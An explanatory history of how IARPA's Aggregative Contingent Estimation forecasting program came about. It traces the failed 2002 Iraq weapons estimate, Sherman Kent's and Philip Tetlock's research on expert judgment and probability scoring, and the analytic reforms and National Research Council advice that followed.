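# Origins of IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program

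## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate and why it failed

Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) was a US government research program to measure and improve forecasts of world events by combining many people's judgments. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced it in June 2010 and invited research teams to submit proposals. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence community, the government agencies that collect and analyze intelligence. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which a 2004 law created to oversee those agencies. The program's founding papers do not mention Iraq. But in 2002 the intelligence community had told Congress and the president that Iraq possessed weapons it did not have, and much of the argument that followed was about how certain the analysts had sounded and what grounds they had for that certainty.

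The U.S. intelligence agencies made their error about Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal written judgment on a major question that the agencies prepare together. Such an estimate typically takes three to six months, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). One senior officer manages the draft, and specialists from each agency comment on it and meet to argue over the wording. An agency that cannot persuade the others may add a dissenting footnote. Outside experts usually review the text before the agency heads approve it.

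The Iraq estimate took about three weeks. Four senators on the committee asked for it in September 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorize a war. To save time, the drafters borrowed language from existing papers. They circulated a first version on September 23 and met with analysts for one day, and the agency heads approved the estimate on October 1. The drafters skipped the outside review, and a senior official later told Senate staff that outsiders would only have supplied an "amen chorus." *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* (Colby and Baker, 2014) describes the estimate as an important part of the basis for Congress's October vote to authorize force.

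### What the agencies claimed

The White House released the main findings in July 2003, and Representative Peter King copied them into the Congressional Record (*Key Judgments*, 2003). The agencies had written without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." They thought Iraq had restarted production of mustard gas, sarin and VX. In a single sentence, they conceded that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile and estimated that it probably held at least 100 metric tons of agent and possibly 500. They judged that Iraq was researching, producing and weaponizing biological agents, that most of this work was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War, and that Iraq had mobile production facilities. Most agencies also believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. They expected it to have a weapon between 2007 and 2009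 if it had to make its own bomb material.

The agencies attached confidence labels to some of these claims. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, moderate confidence in the nuclear forecast, and low confidence in their ability to say when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. They did not give a number for any of these labels. The classified version opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the unclassified paper that the CIA released to the public the same month, is even firmer because it omits "We judge that" and begins the sentence with "Iraq has."

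The longest dissent came from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), whose full statement appears in *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). INR accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain related capabilities. It did not think the detected activities made "a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program, and it declined to predict when Iraq might get a bomb. The Energy Department agreed with the estimate that the nuclear program was under way but doubted that some aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were part of it. Air Force intelligence thought Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, while the other agencies thought they were probably for delivering biological agents. The declassified text records no dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological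 weapons.

US and allied forces invaded in March 2003 and found no such stockpiles. That August, the CIA's director, George Tenet (2003), wrote in *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, "We stand by the judgments in the NIE." *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, summarizes the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion. The group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear capability after 1991. It also found no stocks of biological agent, no mobile biological plants, no substantial chemical stockpile and no credible sign of renewed chemical production. The agencies had been wrong about almost everything except Iraq's missiles, some of which exceeded the range that the United Nations allowed.

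### Three causes

President George W. Bush had appointed that commission in February 2004, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. In the letter that opens its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the WMD Commission called the agencies "dead wrong" and named three main causes: the agencies had collected little good information, made serious errors in analyzing it, and failed to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumption. The Senate committee had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier.

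The biological weapons claims show how poor the collection was. Almost everything the agencies believed about Iraq's supposed mobile plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence controlled access to him. The political scientist Robert Jervis recounts in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that direct American contact with Curveball was limited to one meeting, and that the American who attended came away doubting him. Analysts in Washington worked from summaries of German summaries and had little to check them against. The United States had relied heavily on UN inspectors until they left in 1998, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that after that the United States had no human source inside Iraq reporting on the weapons programs.

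The commission used the aluminum tubes to illustrate errors of analysis. Most agencies believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because the tubes could be used that way and Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in artillery rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraqi officials said the tubes were for rockets, analysts took this as a cover story. The commission wrote in *Case Study* that the analysts had, in effect, built a theory that almost no fact could disprove. The CIA tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department's centrifuge experts. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," one CIA analyst told Senate staff. Jervis adds that the Army's center for ground weapons had wrongly advised that the tubes were poor material for rockets,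 which left the doubters without a convincing alternative.

Senate investigators traced the estimate of up to 500 tons of chemical agent back through a series of earlier judgments. Analysts had treated the presence of a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From that they inferred that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, and from the movements they inferred that Iraq had resumed production and enlarged its stockpile. The committee called this "layering," and objected less to the inferences than to the failure to carry the uncertainty of each one into the next. For example, if each of three steps is 80 percent likely given that the previous one is true, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. A reader who sees only the last step could mistake it for an 80 percent judgment.

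The committee linked these failures to what it called group think, a shared presumption so strong that nobody used the agencies' established procedures for challenging assumptions. Jervis objects that the term applies to small, close-knit groups, whereas many Iraq analysts worked in relative isolation. He accepts the looser point that each person drew confidence from everyone else's agreement. Analysts also overestimated how many independent sources they had, so some of the apparent corroboration was the same information repeated.

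Political pressure is a rival explanation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) pointed to the vice president's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw reports, the speed of the estimate and its unusual number of dissents. Both official inquiries found no evidence that pressure had changed the judgments, though the White House had limited the commission to examining the agencies' performance, not policymakers' conduct. Jervis gives stronger reasons to doubt this explanation. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war held the same belief about Iraq's weapons, and American analysts resisted heavier pressure to endorse the claim that Saddam and al-Qaeda had a working alliance. He does suspect that politics explains why the agencies did not reconsider after UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found nothing.

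### Correct or reasonable

It is easy to determine whether the judgment was correct, but that does not show whether it was reasonable given the evidence in October 2002. The Senate committee itself observed that skillful analysis can turn out completely wrong and careless analysis completely right.

Jervis thinks the central conclusion was reasonable. Saddam had used chemical weapons in his war with Iran and had hidden a large nuclear program before 1991. He had money and skilled technicians, and he obstructed inspectors though this greatly harmed his country. Hidden weapons seemed a better explanation for all this than what investigators later concluded, which was that Saddam had given up the weapons to get sanctions lifted while trying to look armed to deter Iran and hold on to power at home. His scientists would not account for missing anthrax partly because they had dumped it near one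 of his palaces and feared his anger. An analyst who proposed this explanation in 2002 would have persuaded no one. Jervis argues that better work would have made the judgments "less certain" without reversing them. The evidence was enough to win a civil suit against Saddam, where the more probable account wins, but the agencies wrote as if it would satisfy a criminal court.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who led one of ACE's research teams, and the journalist Dan Gardner take up this argument in their book *Superforecasting*, in a passage that Econlib (2015) reprinted. They write that people asked whether a judgment was reasonable tend to answer the easier question of whether it came true. They accept Jervis's verdict and regard it as devastating. In their view, the estimate's flat "Baghdad has" allowed no possibility that the agencies were wrong. Had the agencies put the chance at 60 or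 70 percent, members of Congress who wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt might have voted differently. Jervis, however, thinks no honest reading of the evidence would have changed the decision to invade. Both views are speculative, but they are compatible because Jervis is thinking mainly of the president, while Tetlock and Gardner are thinking of Congress.

The commission was harsher. It wrote that the agencies "could and should have come much closer" to the truth, and it rejected bad luck as an explanation. It did not fault analysts for suspecting that Iraq had kept weapons, but it criticized them for letting that suspicion harden until they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had none. It also said that nobody had considered whether Saddam might have destroyed the weapons. Yet his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995, had told interviewers that the old chemical and biological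 material was gone. Jervis says he cannot explain the neglect of this testimony.

Silberman, whom Colby and Baker quote, thought the agencies should have written "we really don't know." Jervis thought they should have written that Iraq probably had some weapons. The commission has the stronger case on the nuclear question, because INR looked at the evidence in 2002 and did not reach the other agencies' conclusion, which shows that a less mistaken judgment was possible. But INR said only that the evidence was inadequate, not that Iraq had no nuclear program, and this is the kind of improvement Jervis describes. His view is harder to fault on chemical and biological weapons, where no agency dissented and foreign services agreed. Both sides think the agencies claimed too much certainty, but they disagree about how much certainty would have remained after careful work.

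### How to score a probability

Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether the agencies were overconfident. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, points out that few people would have noticed that the agencies sounded too sure if Saddam had turned out to have active programs. An inquiry that begins only after a failure will always find overconfidence. A fairer test needs numerical estimates and a rule for scoring them, applied to successes as well as failures.

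Calibration and discrimination both matter in probability forecasts. An analyst is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 70 percent of the things the analyst calls 70 percent likely happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A weather forecaster who said "30 percent" every morning in a city where it rains on 30 percent of days would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella because they would be the same on wet and dry days.

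The quadratic score reflects both. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The agencies expressed their confidence in words in 2002, so the probabilities in this example are invented. If one analyst had put the chance that Iraq had the weapons at 95 percent and another at 70 percent, the first would have scored 0.95², or 0.9025, and the second 0.70², or 0.49, because no weapons were found. Both would have been wrong, but the more confident analyst's score would have been nearly twice as high.

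Suppose the two analysts assess many such claims, 70 percent of which are true, and each gives the same answer every time. A third analyst always says 50 percent.

| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Average when 70 percent are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| 70 percent | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

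The analyst who says 95 percent gets an average score of 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. If a share *q* of the claims is true and the analyst always says *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. When *q* is 0.7, the first term is 0.21, which is the best possible average for anyone who gives every claim the same probability.

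Discrimination can lower the score. Suppose the claims fall into two equal groups, one true 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. An analyst who can tell the groups apart, and says 90 percent for one and 50 percent for the other, averages 0.17. This analyst and the one who always says 70 percent are both perfectly calibrated, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from knowing which claims are more likely to be true.

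A single case reveals very little about an analyst's calibration. A perfectly calibrated analyst who says 95 percent will be wrong about one time in 20, and Iraq might have been that time. One case can even give an overconfident analyst the better score. Had the weapons existed, the overconfident analyst would have scored 0.0025 and the careful one 0.09, and when 70 percent of claims are true, this happens in seven cases out of ten. Counting the chemical, biological and nuclear judgments as three separate tests does not help much, because their errors were connected. The judgments shared a presumption about Saddam, and Curveball's stories about biological weapons apparently led analysts of the chemical program to make their own estimates more certain.

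An analyst who assigns 95 percent confidence to each of 20 unrelated claims should expect one to be wrong, and six wrong would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Nobody can do this check with verbal estimates alone. Jervis notes that the British inquiry into the same failure found that readers took "likely" and "probable" to mean different things, while the intelligence staff used them interchangeably. Checking calibration requires collecting numerical probabilities on many questions before the answers are known, then comparing them with the outcomes.

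## Research on expert judgment before the program

Half a century before the Iraq estimate, Sherman Kent of the CIA tried to attach numbers to intelligence judgments. In a National Intelligence Estimate of March 1951, the agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The planners had assumed they were much lower. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalled that he then asked the same question of the other members of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

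Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that tied five expressions to numbers:

| Expression | Probability | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93 percent | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75 percent | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50 percent | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30 percent | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7 percent | about 5 points |

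They reserved "possible," with no adjective in front of it, for things whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues pinned the table to their office walls, and others laughed at it. The opponents, whom Kent called "poets," thought he was giving language a false precision. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and the CIA later wrote in an introduction to the essay that his efforts to quantify "did not prevail." *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by his colleague Wark, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

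Kent hoped that "we judge," then coming into use, would mean the same as "probably." Read that way, the "We judge" at the start of the classified Iraq estimate meant there was about one chance in four that the agencies were wrong. But the agencies had never adopted his scale, so readers had no reason to interpret the phrase that way. With a shared vocabulary, readers would have known what the analysts meant, but finding out whether the analysts were well calibrated would still have required comparing their judgments with what happened.

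### How Tetlock tested the experts

Philip Tetlock began scoring forecasts in the 1980s, during the debate over how to deal with the Soviet Union. In *How to Win at Forecasting* (2012), he recalled that neither liberals nor conservatives had predicted the direction Mikhail Gorbachev would take, yet almost everyone had a compelling explanation afterward. He ran a series of small forecasting tournaments between 1984 and 2003 and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock had been collecting forecasts for well over a decade before the invasion of Iraq, although the publisher's description of the book opens with the intelligence failures there.

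Philip Tetlock's 284 experts included academics, government officials and journalists who commented on politics for a living, and 96 percent of them had postgraduate training. He asked them whether apartheid would end peacefully, whether Quebec would secede from Canada and whether the dot-com bubble would burst. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes the usual format. Each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them, so seven points meant a probability of 70 percent. For an election, the outcomes might be that the government lost strength, kept its position or gained. For economic growth, they might be a rate below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent.

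This format explains why accounts of the study differ on its size. The blog post *the dismal performance* (2010) gives a total of 82,361 predictions, while Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”* gives 28,000. The larger figure counts every probability separately. Dividing it by three gives about 27,450 sets of probabilities, one for each time an expert answered a question.

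Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination and compared them with the forecasts of simple rules. One rule, which he nicknamed the dart-throwing chimpanzee, gave every outcome the same probability. Another always predicted that current trends would continue.

The chimpanzee is harder to beat than it sounds because it is never overconfident. The table below shows three invented experts who each pick the right outcome 60 percent of the time. Each expert splits the remaining probability equally between the other two outcomes. The quadratic score is an average over the three outcomes.

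| Probability given to the favorite | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average when right 60 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.005 | 0.572 | 0.232 |
| 80 percent | 0.020 | 0.487 | 0.207 |
| 60 percent | 0.080 | 0.347 | 0.187 |
| Chimpanzee (one third each) | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

All three experts pick the right outcome almost twice as often as a random guesser would, but the one who states 90 percent confidence still scores worse than the guesser.

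### What he found

Tetlock's experts were overconfident. He recalled that when they said they were 80 or 90 percent sure, they were often right only 60 or 70 percent of the time. According to the essay by Gardner and Tetlock that opened a 2011 Cato Unbound debate, the experts' average score was slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple extrapolation. They barely beat chance on events more than about a year away.

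In his book, as quoted in Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, Tetlock wrote that the returns to knowledge diminish "disconcertingly quickly" and that he saw no reason to expect distinguished specialists to read an emerging situation better than attentive newspaper readers. He also found that experts in demand were more overconfident than obscure ones, and that liberals, moderates and conservatives did about equally badly.

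The average expert did slightly better than chance. Many people overstated the result, taking it to mean that experts know no more than a chimpanzee, and the post *the dismal performance* even says the vast majority did worse than chance. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that people who were not experts did worse than the experts, while statistical models did better. How far ahead a forecast looks also matters. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, introducing Tetlock's 2012 talk, called accurate political forecasting close to impossible, but he was speaking of the long term. Gardner and Tetlock warned against using the results to justify know-nothing populism.

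The average also combines two kinds of expert whose accuracy differed greatly. Tetlock named them after Isaiah Berlin's essay *The Hedgehog and the Fox*. Hedgehogs have one big theory and apply it with confidence. Foxes draw on many ideas, criticize their own reasoning and doubt that anyone can predict politics very well. The foxes were more accurate. Gardner and Tetlock wrote that the chimpanzee would have beaten the hedgehogs soundly, while the foxes would have beaten the chimpanzee and sometimes the extrapolation rule, though not by much. In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte explains that hedgehogs did worse partly because they predicted too much change, which the extrapolation rule never does.

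Experts who had been wrong often defended their theories. Some said that the Soviet Union would have survived if the plotters against Gorbachev had been better organized, or that Canada would still break up eventually. Others said they had made "the right mistake," because the opposite error would have been more dangerous. The WMD Commission thought that analysts working on Iraq had similarly explained away evidence against their theory.

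Averaging many people's probabilities reduces the damage that any one overconfident person can do. Suppose that two members of Kent's board had written down 20 percent and 80 percent for an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951. No attack came, so their quadratic scores would have been 0.04 and 0.64, an average of 0.34. The mean of their forecasts, 50 percent, would have scored 0.25. The improvement of 0.09 is exactly the variance of the two forecasts, the average squared distance from their mean (0.3²). This holds for any group and any outcome:

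score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − variance of the forecasts

An unweighted average therefore never scores worse than the typical member of the group, and it gains most when people disagree sharply, as hedgehogs with opposing theories do. This is true of Tetlock's experts whenever several of them answered the same question. An individual can still beat the average, as the board member who said 20 percent would have, but nobody could have known in advance which member to trust.

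### What the critics said

The economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's book but thought it made experts look worse than they are. In a 2007 Econlib post about his review for *Critical Review*, he wrote that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps." Tetlock had deliberately avoided questions that specialists would find dumb. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, Caplan argues that this excluded questions on which experts firmly agree, so the study shows only that they are overconfident about disputed ones. This is a good point, and it limits what the book can show about expertise in general. It matters less for intelligence agencies, because policymakers seldom need an estimate of something everyone agrees on. IARPA's tournament later kept the restriction. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers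 chose questions with reasonable answers between 10 and 90 percent.

*Critical Review* devoted a symposium to the book in 2010. One objection there, similar to Caplan's, was that politicians seize on experts' most extreme opinions and overlook the large areas where experts agree and are fairly reliable. *Putting political experts to the test*, by Zeljka Buturovic, notes that Tetlock did not address whether experts can predict the effects of a policy. Those effects are hard to know even in hindsight, because nobody sees what would have happened without the policy.

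The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita agreed that expert judgment is a poor guide to the future but thought Tetlock had tested the wrong people. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argued that Tetlock had chosen experts for their factual knowledge rather than their command of theory and method. In his view, a career spent studying China teaches someone many facts about the country but no reliable way to turn them into forecasts. Few scholars of international politics used quantitative methods, so he thought the study was hardly a fair test of general theories, the hedgehogs' approach. He favored game-theory models, which predict what each party to a dispute will do given what it expects from the others.

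Tetlock had already expressed doubts about such models in a 2009 review, citing a contest in the *Financial Times*. Readers had to choose a number between 0 and 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. If everyone guesses at random, the average is 50, so a clever reader says 33. If everyone is that clever, the answer is 22, and a reader who keeps reasoning this way reaches zero, which is the game-theory solution. The actual answer was about 18. Bueno de Mesquita replied that the readers were playing a different game, in which a higher guess could be rational because many people would tie at zero and each have only a tiny chance of the prize.

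The more important disagreement was over evidence. Bueno de Mesquita had claimed a 90 percent success rate, citing a CIA report. Tetlock wanted peer-reviewed results from "open, level-playing-field competition" among methods. Bueno de Mesquita accepted that standard and said he had met it, with hundreds of published forecasts and several direct comparisons with rival models. By his own account, his model did well on European Union decisions in 1994, rival models did better in a larger test in 2006, and a newer version of his model then outperformed them on the same data. Many of these cases were negotiated decisions, so the results don't show how the models would do on Tetlock's much wider range of questions. But both men had come to want a test in which every method forecasts the same events before anyone knows the outcome.

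Tetlock closed the symposium with a reply titled *Second Thoughts about Expert Political Judgment*. When the economist John Cochrane defended the hedgehogs the following year, Gardner and Tetlock answered in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that each of his arguments had already been considered in the book or the symposium. Tetlock also addressed an objection associated with the writer Nassim Taleb, that rare and unforeseeable shocks shape history and that practice on ordinary questions will make people complacent about them. He said there was no evidence for this, and he expected that people who learned humility about predicting the next year would also be humbler about the distant future.

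Other critics told Tetlock that he was politically naive, because pundits are paid to entertain and flatter an audience, not to be accurate. If incentives were the whole explanation, national security officials, who have strong reasons to be accurate, should do better. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, examined more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. He found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, the kind of error the agencies made about Iraq. However, researchers who scored 1,514 forecasts from one strategic intelligence unit's reports, written over about six years, found very good calibration and discrimination. Those forecasts came from finished reports rather than individual survey answers, which may account for some of the difference.

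### Rieber's case for testing methods

The philosopher Steven Rieber brought this kind of research to the intelligence agencies. In "Intelligence Analysis and Judgmental Calibration," a 2004 article in the *International Journal of Intelligence and CounterIntelligence*, he argued for training analysts in calibration by giving them feedback on their judgments. Most of the evidence for such training came from other fields. Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, who soon learn whether they were right, are very well calibrated, while doctors and corporate executives tend to be overconfident. There was also a little evidence about analysts themselves from a 1975 study, which found a small but consistent bias toward overconfidence in their forecasts of military events.

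None of this proved that training would work on world politics, where outcomes may take months to become known and may still be ambiguous. Better evidence came from IARPA's tournaments. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training in probability judgment improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11 percent compared with an untrained control group.

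Rieber was by then a scholar in residence at the CIA's Kent Center for Analytic Tradecraft. In December 2005, he and Neil Thomason, a philosopher of science at the University of Melbourne, called for a research institute modeled on the National Institutes of Health. *Creation of a National Institute for Analytic Methods* (Rieber and Thomason, 2005) proposed that the institute fund experiments on how analysts reason and how they report their conclusions. It suggested an eventual budget of 1 to 2 percent of the NIH's, which was then about $28 billion a year, or several hundred million dollars for the new institute.

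They argued that experienced people are often wrong about which methods work. For decades, doctors had given steroids to patients with head injuries because the injuries cause swelling and steroids reduce it. Then a study of more than 10,000 patients indicated that the treatment increased deaths. Police officers taught a popular anti-drug course in American schools, but two randomized trials with nearly 9,000 students found that it had no significant effect on drug use.

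Rieber and Thomason thought the reforms proposed after Iraq might be making the same mistake. The Senate committee and the WMD Commission had both recommended devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against the prevailing view, without mentioning the research on whether devil's advocates help. Rieber and Thomason found that research mixed. In one experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. An official devil's advocate could also leave a group with the comforting feeling that it had considered every side.

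Rieber and Thomason listed more promising methods, including feedback on accuracy, averaging separate forecasts, consulting statistical models and diagramming arguments. They cited Tetlock's book for the finding that open-minded people who distrust grand theories make better judgments about international affairs. But researchers had tested almost none of this on analysts working on intelligence problems. Rieber and Thomason wanted to try each method first on university students, then on contractors with security clearances, some of them former analysts, and only then on working analysts, to avoid wasting the analysts' time. They also wanted research on Kent's old problem of how to express probability, including whether analysts should use words, numbers or both.

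## Reforms after Iraq and the National Research Council's advice

Congress responded to the intelligence failures of the early 2000s mainly by reorganizing the agencies. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and made its director responsible for getting semi-independent agencies to work together as one. The law was in large part a response to the September 11 attacks, after which investigators faulted the agencies for not sharing information. *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a report by a National Research Council committee of scientists, describes ODNI's creation as the "latest and most serious effort" to integrate the agencies. More than 40 major studies had examined the problem of integration since 1947.

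One provision of the law fits the Iraq failure better. It required ODNI to assign someone to ensure that finished reports were timely, objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources, and that they followed "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft." ODNI's *Objectivity* quotes this passage. The Senate committee had published its Iraq report earlier that year. The WMD Commission did not report until March 2005, so its findings could influence only how ODNI carried out the law.

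### Standards for written analysis

The director, Mike McConnell, issued the standards as Intelligence Community Directive 203 in June 2007. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* quotes the directive's demand for assessments "not distorted or altered with the intent of supporting or advocating" a policy. ODNI's January 2015 revision, *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives and point out changes from earlier judgments. Under these rules, analysts writing the Iraq estimate would have had to explain how heavily the claim about mobile weapons plants depended on Curveball and state that they were assuming Saddam had kept his weapons.

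The revision also took up Kent's old idea of tying words to numbers:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5 percent |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20 percent |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45 percent |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55 percent |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80 percent |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95 percent |
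| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99 percent |

ODNI's Office of Analytic Integrity and Standards reviewed finished reports against the standards. In November 2007, it held a symposium on what analysts could learn from journalists, according to beSpacific's *DNI Addresses the DNI's Office of Analytic Integrity and Standards Symposium*. The 2015 directive requires each agency to run its own reviews as well, and ODNI must report its findings to Congress and pick out good examples for training.

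These reviews check how analysts reasoned and wrote, not whether their forecasts came true. Accuracy is one of the nine tradecraft standards in the 2015 directive, which notes that clear wording makes it possible to assess accuracy later but does not require anyone to do so. Suppose an analyst writes 20 well-sourced reports, each calling an event "likely" and explaining why. All 20 could earn top marks even if only six of the events happened, although "likely" implies that between 11 and 16 would.

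The agencies assumed that analysts who follow good procedures make more accurate judgments. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) pointed out that the agencies could check this by comparing supervisors' ratings of analysts' methods with the accuracy of the same analysts' later forecasts. (Barbara Mellers, also a psychologist, led an ACE team with Tetlock.) They warned that managers might give better ratings to analysts they agreed with. *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* (2019) also questions whether the rating scale is reliable and whether it is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure.

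Later research suggests that it matters whether forecasters are judged on their methods or their results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their methods, their results, both or neither. Forecasters who had to answer for something did better than those who did not, and answering for results improved accuracy.

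### The National Research Council's study

In 2008, ODNI asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to assess how the behavioral and social sciences could help intelligence analysts. The council appointed a committee of 13 volunteers, led by Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The National Research Council lists Tetlock as a member, along with Bueno de Mesquita, his opponent in the argument over *Expert Political Judgment*. Over 30 months, the committee heard from ODNI staff and intelligence officers, held classified discussions with working analysts and ran a public workshop. The members presented their report in Washington on March 28, 2011, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *New Report Urges US Intelligence Community To Improve Analyses Using Methods, Research* (2011).

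The committee complained that the agencies had adopted structured analytic techniques without testing them systematically. These are routines that make analysts set out their reasoning, and former intelligence officers designed most of them to counter biases such as group think. Richards Heuer, a retired CIA officer, developed the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each hypothesis, then counts how much of the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis.

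The National Research Council noted that this method ignores how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with. It can also hide how little a piece of evidence proves. A country that puts its forces on alert might be planning an attack or trying to deter one. Suppose an attack starts out 10 percent likely, and that countries go on alert 90 percent of the time before attacking and 60 percent of the time when they only want to deter. The alert then raises the chance of an attack to

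(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14 percent.

A table that records only that the alert is consistent with both hypotheses leaves out the numbers that produce this answer.

The committee saw theoretical reasons why structured techniques might improve analysis and why they might interfere with it, and thought only experiments could show when each would happen. Like Rieber and Thomason, it pointed to medicine, where right-heart catheterization was standard practice until a rigorous evaluation found that the procedure increased death rates.

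Some officials did not want to wait for such tests. The National Research Council's *Field Evaluation in the Intelligence and Counterintelligence Context* (2010) reports that Anthony Veney, a counterintelligence official at US Central Command, pleaded for a portable lie detector at a workshop in September 2009. "We don't have time for years and years of research," he said, adding that he was losing friends in the field. Robert Fein, a forensic psychologist, replied that scientists had to resist this pressure to some extent to do the work correctly.

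In Recommendation 2 of its 2011 report, the National Research Council called for performance tests of every analytic method. It said each intelligence report should state its method, subject and conclusions in a standard format, describe the analysts' backgrounds and collaborations, and give numerical probabilities for the events it forecasts. The agencies would store this information in a database and use it to learn which methods, teams and kinds of training were associated with accuracy. The committee's first sample judgment was a 75 percent chance that "country A has a stockpile of biological weapons." The agencies had made this kind of claim about Iraq without giving a numerical probability.

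The committee also proposed an "Analytical Olympics," in which analysts and methods would compete to give the best-calibrated probabilities for clearly defined outcomes. Calibration alone would be a poor way to pick the winner, so the contest would also need to reward discrimination, as the quadratic score does. The committee wanted analysts to receive their own results as feedback, and it urged ODNI to use the numbers for learning, not for "destructive criticism."

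The committee also wanted the agencies to test prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell contracts on whether an event will happen. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens and nothing otherwise, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of 70 percent. The Defense Department's research agency had proposed a market on policy questions and then canceled it. The committee called this a "misadventure" but still thought the idea deserved a proper evaluation.

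### Whether the committee influenced ACE

The National Research Council's report appeared about nine months after IARPA's June 2010 call for proposals, so its publication cannot have prompted ACE. Later accounts can obscure this order. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) date the report to 2010 and say that their work in IARPA's tournament implemented one of the report's key recommendations. The work does match the recommendation, but this does not show where IARPA got the idea.

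The committee's discussions could have influenced the program, since they began well before the call and ODNI, IARPA's parent, was paying for the study. In its acknowledgments, the National Research Council thanks "many ODNI staff" for presentations but does not name them or mention IARPA. Better evidence of contact comes from the separate workshop in September 2009. The National Research Council's *Workshop Agenda and Participants* lists Rieber (by then at ODNI), Adam Russell of IARPA, and two members of Fischhoff's committee as registered attendees. Neil Thomason, who had written with Rieber about testing analytic methods, helped plan the workshop and spoke there about competing hypotheses.

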